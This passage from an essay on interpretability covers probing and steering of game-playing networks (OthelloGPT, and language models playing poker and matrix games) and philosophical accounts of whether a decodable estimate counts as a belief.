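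The new probes also made editing easier. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps, but Nanda and colleagues only added a probe's direction at each layer. They tested this on 1,000 positions by comparing the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Editing the activations to change a disc's colour reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and editing them to erase a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

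They compared their edits with making no edit, not with making random edits. This matters little here, because a random edit is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular altered board. It would matter a great deal in poker, where a network often has only two or three actions to choose from and a random edit could easily turn a check into a bet.

The model used its internal board but may not have relied on it alone. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right list of moves before the layer where the probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But edits to the internal board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one way to find legal moves. A poker network could similarly have both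 an estimate that affects its bluffs and a simpler rule that produces many of the same bets.

### Where the Othello edits break down

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a similar model and found that editing one square could also affect another. In one position, changing a corner disc should not have affected the legal moves, but it also changed the decoded colour of a neighbouring disc, and the model wrongly gave a legal move a low probability. The directions for neighbouring squares overlap, perhaps because the model mixes them or because the probe uses one square as a clue to the next. Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6, but replacing the entire board worked best at layers 4 and 5.

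Baldwin's most relevant experiment for poker used players with a preferred corner. They made the legal move closest to that corner on 80% of their turns and moved at random on the rest. Their preference is a little like an opponent's readiness to fold, because the model is never given it and has to infer it from earlier moves. A linear probe identified the corner with up to 99% accuracy. However, a probe on the original model, which had no reason to represent such preferences, reached 93% because discs accumulate near the preferred corner.

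Steering changed this model's predictions only partly. When Baldwin pushed it from the top left towards the top right, a move on the right became the most probable, but the previous top move still ranked above the other legal moves. Pushing towards the opposite corner never fully reversed the preference, at any strength. A stronger push made the model give all moves similar probabilities, whether or not they were legal. The push also scrambled the decoded board, which later layers restored. Although a probe had read the preference almost perfectly, pushing along the probe's direction was a poor way to change it.

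Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, offer one account of why directions overlap. Ordinary probes treat the board as 192 separate facts, one for each of three contents on each of 64 squares. Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square *s*, one vector *f* for each possible content *c*, and a way to turn the activations into a matrix *B* that records which goes with which. The score for a given content on a given square is

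*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀.

This probe was about 99% accurate with just over half as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Lee and colleagues also recovered the separate directions from it almost perfectly. In 1,000 test positions, edits based on either kind of probe left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when the edits changed several squares at once. The researchers tried ten strengths for each change in every position, so these results describe well-tuned edits.

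A poker network might represent "I hold a King" and "my opponent holds a King" with a shared component for the King, differing only in the player attached to it. A careless edit could then raise the network's estimates of both its opponent's hand and its own, which the experiment needs to separate.

OthelloGPT is good evidence that a network can use something a probe has decoded. But it predicts legal moves instead of trying to win, so it has no opponent to mislead. The earlier moves determine the board, so it also has no uncertainty to represent, apart from the corner preferences that Baldwin added.

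### Decoded estimates and actions in language models

Sobotka and colleagues used both probes and edits on three open language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, as they played games with hidden information. Besides the three-player Kuhn poker with 20 cards, the models played repeated matrix games and The Chameleon. In the matrix games, two players choose between actions A and B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Every player gives a one-word clue, and the one who doesn't know the word has to bluff.

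The researchers compared linear probes with what the models reported when asked. For an opponent's card in poker, they recorded the probability the model gave to each number from 1 to 20 in its answer. The probes were more accurate in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers compared the activations with the model's own representations of the words instead of training a probe.

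The comparison favours the probes, since only they were trained on hundreds or thousands of correct answers. It still shows that a model's stated estimate can omit information that its activations contain. But Sobotka and colleagues warn against using the gap between the stated and decoded estimates to judge which one a model acts on.

Their check on whether the decoded estimates changed as Bayes' rule requires also covered the models' own reports. Let *b*ₜ(*z*) be the estimated probability that the opponent holds card *z* after turn *t*, and let *o*ₜ be the action the opponent has just taken. For any two cards *z* and *z*′, the correct change is

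log [*b*ₜ(*z*) / *b*ₜ(*z*′)] − log [*b*ₜ₋₁(*z*) / *b*ₜ₋₁(*z*′)] = log [P(*o*ₜ | *z*) / P(*o*ₜ | *z*′)].

The left side comes from the probe or the model's report. For the right side, the researchers gave the language model playing the opponent each possible card in turn and recorded how likely it was to take the same action. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many hands and pairs of cards.

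In ordinary Kuhn poker, an equilibrium bettor bets a King three times as often as a Jack, so after a bet the right side is log 3, or about 1.10. If a second player holding a Queen raises the probability of a King from 0.5 to 0.75, the log odds change by this amount, while a rise to only 0.6 changes them by 0.41. The correlation would still be perfect if every change were too small by the same proportion, so the researchers also measured the slope. For Llama in the matrix games, the slope started near 1 and then fell, which means the model reacted too little to later evidence.

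Neither figure can reveal an error present at the start of a hand. A player who begins each hand by underrating the opponent and then updates correctly gets a perfect score on both. This is a serious omission for someone looking for mistaken beliefs behind bets.

### Did the models use what the probes found?

Sobotka and colleagues tested this by steering the models along the probes' directions. In poker, they pushed the activations towards representing a higher card in the opponent's hand. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved towards what they would have been if the opponent had held such a card and played accordingly. The probabilities moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%, but only about half the time for gpt-oss in poker. The edits also failed in The Chameleon, probably because the directions there didn't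 come from trained probes.

The 70% is evidence of some influence, but random pushes would have been a stricter baseline than a nominal 50%, because a disturbance that only made an overconfident model less sure of its action could bring it closer to the target more than half the time. The poker target is also hard to match by editing an estimate. An opponent with a better card bets differently, so the target reflects a different betting history as well as a different estimate, and a model that used its estimate perfectly might still not match it.

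In another analysis, which involved no edits, the researchers calculated the best response to the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy in each of 1,000 matrix games and compared it with the model's own play. The best response would have earned more in about 95% of games. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. Acting on its decoded estimate would have gained 96.2% of the remaining improvement.

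So the models left valuable information unused, or at least used it poorly. They may have acted on a distorted estimate or a habit instead. Sobotka and colleagues found direct evidence of a habit. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but the probability was much lower and varied widely when it was labelled B. The preference followed the letter when they changed the order of the options. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias and strongly affected the models' choices, but didn't consistently earn them more points.

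The models also showed the opposite pattern, acting well when decoding was poor. In one set of matrix games, the opponent was one of two types. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the frequency with which each type chose A. In a harder version, it gave only each type's payoffs, so the model had to work out how each type would play and compare this with the opponent's past moves. The opponent's type was hardest to decode in this harder version, but Llama chose the best response 94% of the time and Qwen 86%, both more often than in the easiest version.

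Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the past moves and the payoffs, without estimating the type. They offer this only as a hypothesis, because the prompts also differed in how much other information they contained. If they are right, the models acted well without estimating the hidden fact, as a poker network could according to the stored-strategy argument.

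The gap between estimates and actions seems to be smaller in some newer models. If GPT-5.4 mini had played the best response to its own stated estimate, its score would have improved in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three.

### When an edit fails

If steering doesn't change the bet, one possible explanation is that the network doesn't use the estimate. The Othello experiments include examples of several others.

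The network may store the same information in more than one place. A transformer can also read the betting history again at later layers and may rebuild an estimate that researchers changed at an earlier layer. In Baldwin's experiment, later layers restored the scrambled board. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the probe after the edit. If the old estimate has returned by the layers that determine the action, the experiment hasn't tested whether the network uses it. Researchers can then repeat the edit at every later layer, as Nanda and colleagues did.

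Alternatively, the edit may be too strong. Activations far outside their usual range can disrupt everything the network does, as when Baldwin's model began to give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities. Researchers should keep the edited value within the range that occurs in real hands and test whether abilities unrelated to the estimate still work. For example, a poker network that starts to fold when it could check for free is probably malfunctioning.

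Steering along an accurate probe's direction may change other quantities besides the estimate. Suppose one activation equals the estimated chance of a fold plus the size of the pot, and another equals the size of the pot alone, in suitable units. The best linear probe for the chance of a fold subtracts the second from the first. Steering along the probe's direction to raise its output by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the first activation and subtracts 0.1 from the second. The rest of the network then receives the activations it would get if the estimated chance of a fold were 0.2 higher and the pot were 0.1 smaller. A smaller pot makes a bluff less attractive, so the two changes may cancel and the bet may stay the same.

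One remedy is to replace the probe's direction with the average difference in activations between two sets of hands that differ only in what the probe decodes. In this example, if the pots were the same size in both sets, that difference would lie entirely in the first activation.

Sobotka and colleagues argue that the reason steering is weak hardly matters for their purposes, because even if a probe's direction is only one part of a larger representation that controls the action, the model still has accurate information that it doesn't fully exploit. They could still decode the information at the last layers, so the models had not simply lost it. In Llama, the opponent's type became much easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's next action became easier to predict between layers 35 and 40. One would expect this order if the estimate influenced the action, but it doesn't prove that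 the estimate did.

Their argument works for measuring wasted information but is less helpful for explaining a particular bet. If a poker network's bets don't depend on the direction the probe found, the network might be bluffing, based on another version of the same accurate estimate, or it might be mistaken, based on a distorted one.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

A successful edit can also mislead, because patching can change a network's output through a pathway that is normally inactive, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

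Suppose a poker-playing network has three activations. The first, *a*, is an accurate estimate of whether the opponent will fold, but no later part of the network uses it. The second, *b*, is always 0 in real hands. The third, *c*, reflects some surface feature of the betting. The network bets when 2*b* + *c* is high enough, so in real hands only *c* affects the decision, and the bet is a trained response.

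Suppose we patch from a hand in which *a* is 1 into one in which *a* is 0, along the direction that gives *a* and *b* equal weight. A probe along this direction predicts folds perfectly, because *b* never varies in real hands. The patch adds 0.5 to both *a* and *b*, which raises the betting score by 1 and may be enough to turn a check into a bet. The score rises only because the patch switches on a pathway that real hands never use, so the result doesn't show that the estimate of a fold drives the bluff, even though it appears to.

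A random control of the same size wouldn't expose this, since most random directions would have less effect on *b*. A better check is to split the direction into the part that later calculations read and the part they don't, and then patch each separately. Here, patching only *a* does nothing because no later calculation reads it, and patching only *b* does nothing because it replaces a 0 with a 0. If the network used the estimate, the part that later calculations read would differ between the two hands, and patching that part alone would still change the bet.

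The danger is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes the action most. A probe trained only to predict folds, with a penalty on large weights, would give *b* no weight because *b* contains no information. But in a real network few activations are constant, and a probe can give small weights to many that hardly matter in ordinary play.

### Edits over a whole hand

So far the edits have involved a single decision. In a full hand, a changed bet also changes the pot, the opponent's response and every later input to the network.

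Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured effects of this kind in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They had language models play ten-round games, with or without short, non-binding messages before each round, and recorded how often a model switched actions from one round to the next. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. For this game, they computed a direction in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B as the average difference between the activations after a message about mutual benefit and after one about getting the highest score for oneself. For each message, the partner's last action was A as often as B, so it couldn't account for the difference.

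They first added this direction at a single decision, with random directions of equal length as a control. Then they removed it at every decision throughout the game. Removing it at layer 22 of Qwen raised the rate of switching from 6% to 70%. The model was still confident in each round, with the entropy of its choices averaging 0.125, compared with a maximum of 0.693 for an even choice between two actions. The instability appeared only over several rounds.

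The effect on one decision was also a poor guide to the effect on a game. Adding the direction changed Qwen's preference between the actions more at layer 26 than at layer 20. But removing it raised switching by about 10 percentage points at layer 20 and had no clear effect at layer 26.

Lorè and colleagues note that they had no random control for the removal, so they can't say how much of the extra switching was specific to this direction. The direction may also represent the action each message favours instead of the message's meaning. In poker, "the opponent will fold" and "I am about to bet" could be just as hard to separate, and editing the second would change the bet without showing that any estimate drove it.

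The opponent's response can also make the effect of an edit to a poker network hard to interpret. Suppose researchers add a second round of betting to Kuhn poker, and raise a network's estimate of the chance that the opponent will fold, so that it bets a Jack it would have checked. The opponent calls with every King and a third of their Queens, so after a call the chance that they hold the King is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A network that then stops betting is responding correctly to the call. If the researchers counted only its bets over the whole hand, they might conclude that the edit had worn off. They should first measure the effect on one bet with the history held fixed, and then play the same deals to the end with and without the edit.

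## Is an estimate that is decodable but unused a belief?

Suppose a poker network has a policy output and a value head that share most of their layers. During training, the value head learned to predict results partly from an estimate of the opponent's cards in the shared layers, but the policy output never came to depend on that estimate. The designers then delete the value head, which doesn't change any of the network's moves.

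On the last betting round, the network has a hopeless hand, the opponent checks, and the network bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. A linear probe on the shared layers reads a 70% chance that the opponent has a weak hand that will fold, which matches the posterior. At 70%, the bet gains 40 chips on average, and at 10% it would lose 80. But when researchers edit the estimate down to 10%, the network still bets. It bets every hopeless hand after a check because such bets won chips in training.

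The network therefore contains the information that would justify a bluff, but that information does not affect the bet. Whether the network believed the opponent was weak depends on what counts as a belief.

### Counting whatever a probe can decode

Some papers on game-playing agents answer this question by definition. Liu and colleagues say that their football players have "knowledge" of a fact if a linear probe can decode it accurately enough from the agent's memory. Jaderberg and colleagues used a similar definition for capture the flag. Kamel and colleagues use "belief state" for the probability distribution over hidden cards given the history, and argue that an ideal predictor must carry at least that much information. Haile mentions treating a program's recurrent memory as an "implicit belief representation", which takes less computation than maintaining explicit probabilities. If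 decodability is enough for belief, the network in the example believed the opponent was weak, and its bet was a bluff.

The best argument for counting a decodable but unused estimate as a belief is that people have many beliefs they aren't using. A Stratego player who knows that the Spy can capture the 10 still knows it while cooking dinner. If a belief had to affect whatever its owner was doing at the time, people would have hardly any. Researchers can also check whether an estimate is decodable without first working out how the network makes its decisions.

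But the definition is too broad. A log file of the betting also carries information about the opponent's cards, though it has no beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a dictionary and with animal tracks in snow. We can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks without the snow knowing anything about it.

A defender could require the probe to be linear, so that it finds only what the next layer could easily read. This would exclude many log files, because inferring cards from raw bets usually takes more than a weighted sum. But it wouldn't exclude the estimate in the example, which a linear probe can decode even though nothing uses it.

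### The same dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have argued about this for years. In a typical experiment, people look at one of two striped images while a scanner records their brain activity, and a linear classifier learns to tell from the activity which image they saw. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) argues that a common inference from such results is false. The inference, which the paper calls the "decoder's dictum", is that if information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

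The case for the dictum is based on how the brain processes vision. The retina's output already contains all the visual information that a person can act on, so later visual areas can only put it into a form that other neurons can read. On many accounts, neurons read a signal by taking something like a weighted sum of their inputs, as a linear classifier does. So if a linear classifier can read the information, the brain probably can too. AI researchers give much the same reason for preferring linear probes.

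Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any difference that separates the two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In one study, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1, an early, general visual area, and only 65% from V5, a later area that specialises in motion. Classifiers can also miss information that the brain represents. Recordings from single neurons show that certain areas of the macaque brain represent the identity of faces, but researchers couldn't decode it from scans of the same areas.

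Part of the problem comes from the scanner, which averages over blocks of tissue more than two millimetres wide. Researchers who study an artificial network don't have this problem, because they can record every activation exactly. But a probe can still pick up information that the network doesn't use, because it can combine activations in a way that no later layer does.

Showing that the decoded information correlates with behaviour helps, but Ritchie and colleagues don't think it is enough. They describe an experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. Researchers could decode the shape's category from two brain areas, but the decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly in only one of them, which suggests that only this area's information guided the answers. However, an area can also carry information that merely accompanies what the brain uses. In the poker example,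 a check by the opponent both raises the network's estimate that the opponent is weak and triggers the bet, so the network bets more often when the estimate is high, even though the estimate has no effect on the bet.

Ritchie and colleagues would rather test a specific account of how the brain turns the activity into behaviour. For instance, people responded faster when their brain activity was further from the classifier's dividing line, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later stages respond as expected, which is far easier to do in a network than in a brain.

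### Requiring use

Many philosophers think a belief must help guide what its owner does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling something inside a language model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each can be met to different degrees, and all four can be applied to an estimate of an opponent's cards.

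Accuracy means that the estimate is mostly right on questions where one would expect the system to have true beliefs. A proper scoring rule can measure this for probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein would have preferred to require reasonable beliefs, but reasonableness is hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet. It is easy to test in a small poker game, because the posterior is the reasonable estimate. They also don't expect accuracy on every question. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. A poker researcher could similarly require accuracy only in simple, common positions, which leaves room for mistaken beliefs in others.

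Coherence means that the estimates fit together. In Kuhn poker, a player with the Queen should assign probabilities that add up to 1 to the opponent having the King or having the Jack. In Texas hold'em, the chance that the opponent has two aces can't be greater than the chance that they have at least one. The same decoding method should work for combinations, such as "an ace or a king". If it doesn't, the probe may be at fault, especially if it decodes each card separately.

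Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across different subjects. In poker, the same probe should decode the opponent's hand in small and large pots, and before and after the shared cards appear. Herrmann and Levinstein include this requirement mainly because it makes the estimate useful to researchers. They accept that a network could track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single belief-like representation.

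A policy uses an estimate as a belief if the estimate plays the role of a belief in producing the output. This is hard to test in language models because true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them, but the goal changes how it acts on those beliefs. Testing is easier in poker, where the reward is known and researchers can work out in advance how a change in the estimate should affect the bet.

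The estimate in the example could be perfectly accurate, coherent and uniform, but it fails the requirement of use. The network would have bet whether the estimate was 70% or 10%, so the estimate doesn't help explain the bet. On this view, the network had no belief about the opponent's cards, and the bet was a trained response.

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) gives similar criteria for when a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Her test of use requires more than a single edit. Ideally, researchers reduce the information in every form that later layers could plausibly read, while leaving other information nearly unchanged. If the network uses the information,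 it should then do worse in the expected way. A poker network without its card estimate, for example, should become less selective about which opponents it bluffs.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a state represents something when the system has come to use that state to control its behaviour because of what the state indicates. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't represent it in this sense because the tree doesn't use that information. Nor is it enough for the state to cause the behaviour. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the meaning of the words she is singing has no effect on the glass.

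Reward training can produce the kind of link Dretske wanted. If betting wins chips when a certain state indicates a weak opponent, training strengthens the connection from that state to the bet. In the example, training built such a connection to the value head but not to the policy.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points to a difficulty in Dretske's account of learning. In an earlier book, he held that what a state indicates during a learning period fixes its content, so errors are possible only afterwards. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that whatever wrongly triggers the state later would also have triggered it during the learning period, had it occurred then. Suppose every opponent who checked during training had a weak hand. A state triggered by checks could then mean "the opponent is weak" or just "the opponent has checked". If a strong opponent later checks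 as a trap, the state is mistaken only under the first reading.

People have beliefs they aren't using, which is a problem for the view that a belief must be used. Defenders of this view can reply that a belief only has to be ready for use. The cook will rely on what they know about the Spy once they sit down to play, whereas no input would make the estimate in the example affect a move. This is a good reply, but readiness for use is a matter of degree.

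### How much use is enough?

Before the designers deleted the value head, the network used its estimate to predict results but not to choose actions. If they had kept the value head and added a search that compares moves by predicted value, as in Ataraxos, the same estimate would have affected play without any change to the network's weights.

A policy can also use an estimate in some positions and not in others. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player with the Queen might use the chance that the opponent has the King to decide whether to call a bet, but ignore it after a check, when checking is right anyway. Researchers who want to explain a particular bet need to test whether the estimate affected that bet, but it makes more sense to look at all the network's decisions when deciding whether it has a belief at all.

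Even within one decision, a network can use an estimate only partly. Suppose that lowering the estimated chance of a fold should stop the network from betting altogether, but it only reduces the betting rate from 90% to 70%. The estimate has some influence, but something else accounts for most of the bet.

The answer can also depend on the layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations for the objects' positions, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that information later layers never use may be "leftover" from earlier processing. So a poker network may have used an estimate at one layer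 and still carry a copy at a later layer, where nothing uses it.

Editing an estimate can make it seem more important than it is, or less. Hu and colleagues describe how briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once because it disturbs other circuits. Those circuits can work without the region, so the birds recover after permanent damage to it. In language models, later components can partly compensate for a disabled earlier one, which can make the earlier one seem less important.

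Finally, a little more training might lead the policy to use an estimate that it doesn't use now. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires that a system be able to exploit the information in a representation, and lets readers choose their own theory of ability. But Yetman also requires that the information help produce the system's behaviour, which excludes an estimate that the policy would use only after more training. This exclusion seems right, because a frozen network can't retrain itself during a hand, whereas a person can act on a forgotten fact as soon as something reminds them of it. Researchers could still measure how many more hands of training the network needs before its policy uses the estimate, and whether a network that started without the estimate would need more.

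### Judging by behaviour alone

Another tradition holds that an agent's beliefs depend on how it behaves or would behave, not on what researchers find inside it. Frank Ramsey suggested in *Facts and Propositions* (1927) that a chicken can believe a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous simply in the sense that it avoids eating such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences. Daniel Dennett, in *Brainstorms* (1978), recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. That description was useful for predicting the program's play, although nothing in the program stated such a rule.

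For Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing them reveals a real pattern in what it does. Drawing on his work, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) defines a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than listing the data and predicts the data better than chance. Dispositional accounts are similar. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means roughly fitting a familiar profile of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. If someone fits the profile only partly, there may be no plain answer to whether they have the belief. A poker network could have the tendencies to act, but probably few of the tendencies to feel.

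On the behavioural view, the decodable estimate in the example is irrelevant. The rule "bet every hopeless hand after a check" predicts the network's play as well as any belief would, and it is simpler. Suppose another network also bets hopeless hands after a check, but stops when the opponent can't fold or when it is shown that the opponent is strong, and turns down side bets on winning a showdown. A single belief about the opponent would explain much of this. On this view, the second network has that belief even if no probe can find it.

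One argument for this view is that people successfully attributed beliefs to each other for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. They look for such representations in language models because the models' behaviour is limited and their internals are easy to inspect. A failed probe also proves little, since the network may hold the information in a form the probe can't detect.

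A lookup table is the obvious counterexample to the behavioural view. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything its partner could say. He argued that it would have no intelligence, even though it would behave like an intelligent person. The table for Kuhn poker is a tiny version of this machine. A defender of the behavioural view can say that attributing beliefs to the poker table adds nothing, because its twelve numbers already describe its behaviour briefly. But Block's table would be astronomically large, and beliefs would summarise its behaviour very well, so the defender has to accept that the machine has beliefs or add a condition about how it works.

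Defenders can also point out that nobody could build such a machine. Yetman argues that at least some real networks are not lookup tables. When OthelloGPT was trained on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98% of its moves in ordinary games were still legal. Block's objection therefore matters more to the definition of belief than to predictions about real networks. But someone who wants to know why a network bet still needs to look inside it, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every test run so far.

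### Speaking only of information

We could also stop asking about beliefs and report only the measurements. In the example, the shared layers carry accurate information about the opponent's cards, and changing that information doesn't change the bet. Researchers who disagree about whether this counts as a belief can agree on both findings, and it is hard to see what further experiment would settle their disagreement.

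Hofweber and colleagues give a reason to doubt that training on reward alone produces beliefs, even when a network uses its estimates. They hold that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken, while someone who only imagines it is not. The internal states of a language model trained only to predict text serve to improve its predictions, so a false state that helps is not defective. In their view, such a model may have no beliefs, though rewarding it for truthful answers could give it some.

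By this reasoning, a poker policy trained only to win chips has no beliefs either, since a false estimate that wins chips still serves its purpose. The value head is different because its training penalises any gap between its prediction and the result, and Ataraxos's belief network is different because it learned from the opponent's actual pieces. Oddly, this means a program's beliefs could lie in the parts that don't choose its moves.

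However, what training rewards is not necessarily the right standard for judging what it produces. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point against a related argument. Evolution favoured people who had more surviving children, but people still track the truth as a by-product, and a false belief is false even if it helps someone have more children. Similarly, a poker network could come to track its opponent's cards because doing so wins chips.

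Speaking only of information also makes mistakes hard to describe. As *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains, information in the relevant sense is always true, while a representation can be false. If a dry year leaves a tree without a ring, we may misjudge its age, but the tree hasn't made a mistake. A network that bets because it overrates its hand has made a mistake. Someone who speaks only of information would have to say that the network bets as it would if the hand were strong, which comes close to attributing a belief.

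### What it takes to be mistaken

If a network's estimate is always too high, the rest of the network could correct for it, as a probe could. So we can't call the estimate mistaken without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

Suppose a network with a hopeless hand is deciding whether to bet 100 chips into a pot of 100. The bet breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. The network contains a number that is always 0.1 above the true chance of a fold, and it bets when that number is above 0.6, which is exactly when it should. The number differs from the posterior, but it isn't mistaken, because the network uses 0.6 to represent an even chance. If the network instead bet whenever the number was above 0.5, the number would be mistaken, because the network would be using it as if it were the true chance of a fold. It would then bet when the true chance was 45% and lose 10 chips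 on average.

Harding's test separates these cases. Researchers correct the information in the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output improves in the expected way. Subtracting 0.1 from the number makes the first network play worse and the second play better, so only the second was misrepresenting the chance of a fold.

In a game with hidden cards, researchers who correct a player's estimate should set it to the posterior probability rather than to the actual card. Suppose a player with the Queen faces a bet and accurately puts the chance of a King at 0.75. Calling and folding both lose one chip on average. If researchers change the estimate to 1 whenever the opponent has the King and to 0 whenever they have the Jack, the player will fold against every King, call against every Jack, and lose only a quarter of a chip on average. The player does better because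 the edit reveals the opponent's card, even though the original estimate was accurate. Harding's definitions allow the correct answer to be a probability distribution, so researchers can use the posterior.

Yetman rejects the idea that misrepresentation explains failure. A driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map of Toronto on which only the highways are right. Someone who misreads an accurate map will still get lost. The same problem affects the second network. Its estimate is 0.1 too high and it bets when the estimate is above 0.5, but it would play identically with an accurate estimate and a rule to bet above 0.4. The fault could then lie in the rule instead of the estimate.

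Researchers can look for other decisions that depend on the same estimate. If the network also bluffs too often with other bet sizes, and would pay too much for a side bet that the opponent will fold, an inflated estimate of how often the opponent folds would explain all these errors. If the network misuses only this one bet, it more likely has a bad rule for that bet. Attributing a mistaken belief therefore takes evidence from several decisions, whereas a single successful probe can show that the network has information.

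An estimate can't be mistaken in this sense if nothing in the network uses it. If the estimate in the opening example had been 10% instead of 70%, researchers could have called it inaccurate, but the network wouldn't have been wrong about its opponent.

The table below shows how each view classifies a bet with a hopeless hand. It assumes the network contains only one estimate, which covers both how the hand compares with the opponent's and how the opponent will respond. An accurate estimate shows that the hand is losing and the opponent will probably fold, while a distorted one overrates the hand. The first row also assumes the probe reports any distortion instead of correcting it.

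| View | Accurate, used | Accurate, unused | Distorted, used | Distorted, unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability is enough | Bluff | Bluff | Honest bet on a mistaken belief | Honest bet on a mistaken belief |
| Use is required | Bluff | Trained response | Honest bet on a mistaken belief, if other decisions show the same error | Trained response |
| Behaviour is enough | Bluff, if the network's other behaviour fits | Depends only on the network's other behaviour | Honest bet on a mistaken belief, if the network's other behaviour fits | Depends only on the network's other behaviour |
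| Speak only of information | Accurate information causes the bet | Accurate information is present but has no effect | A biased signal causes the bet | A biased signal is present but has no effect |
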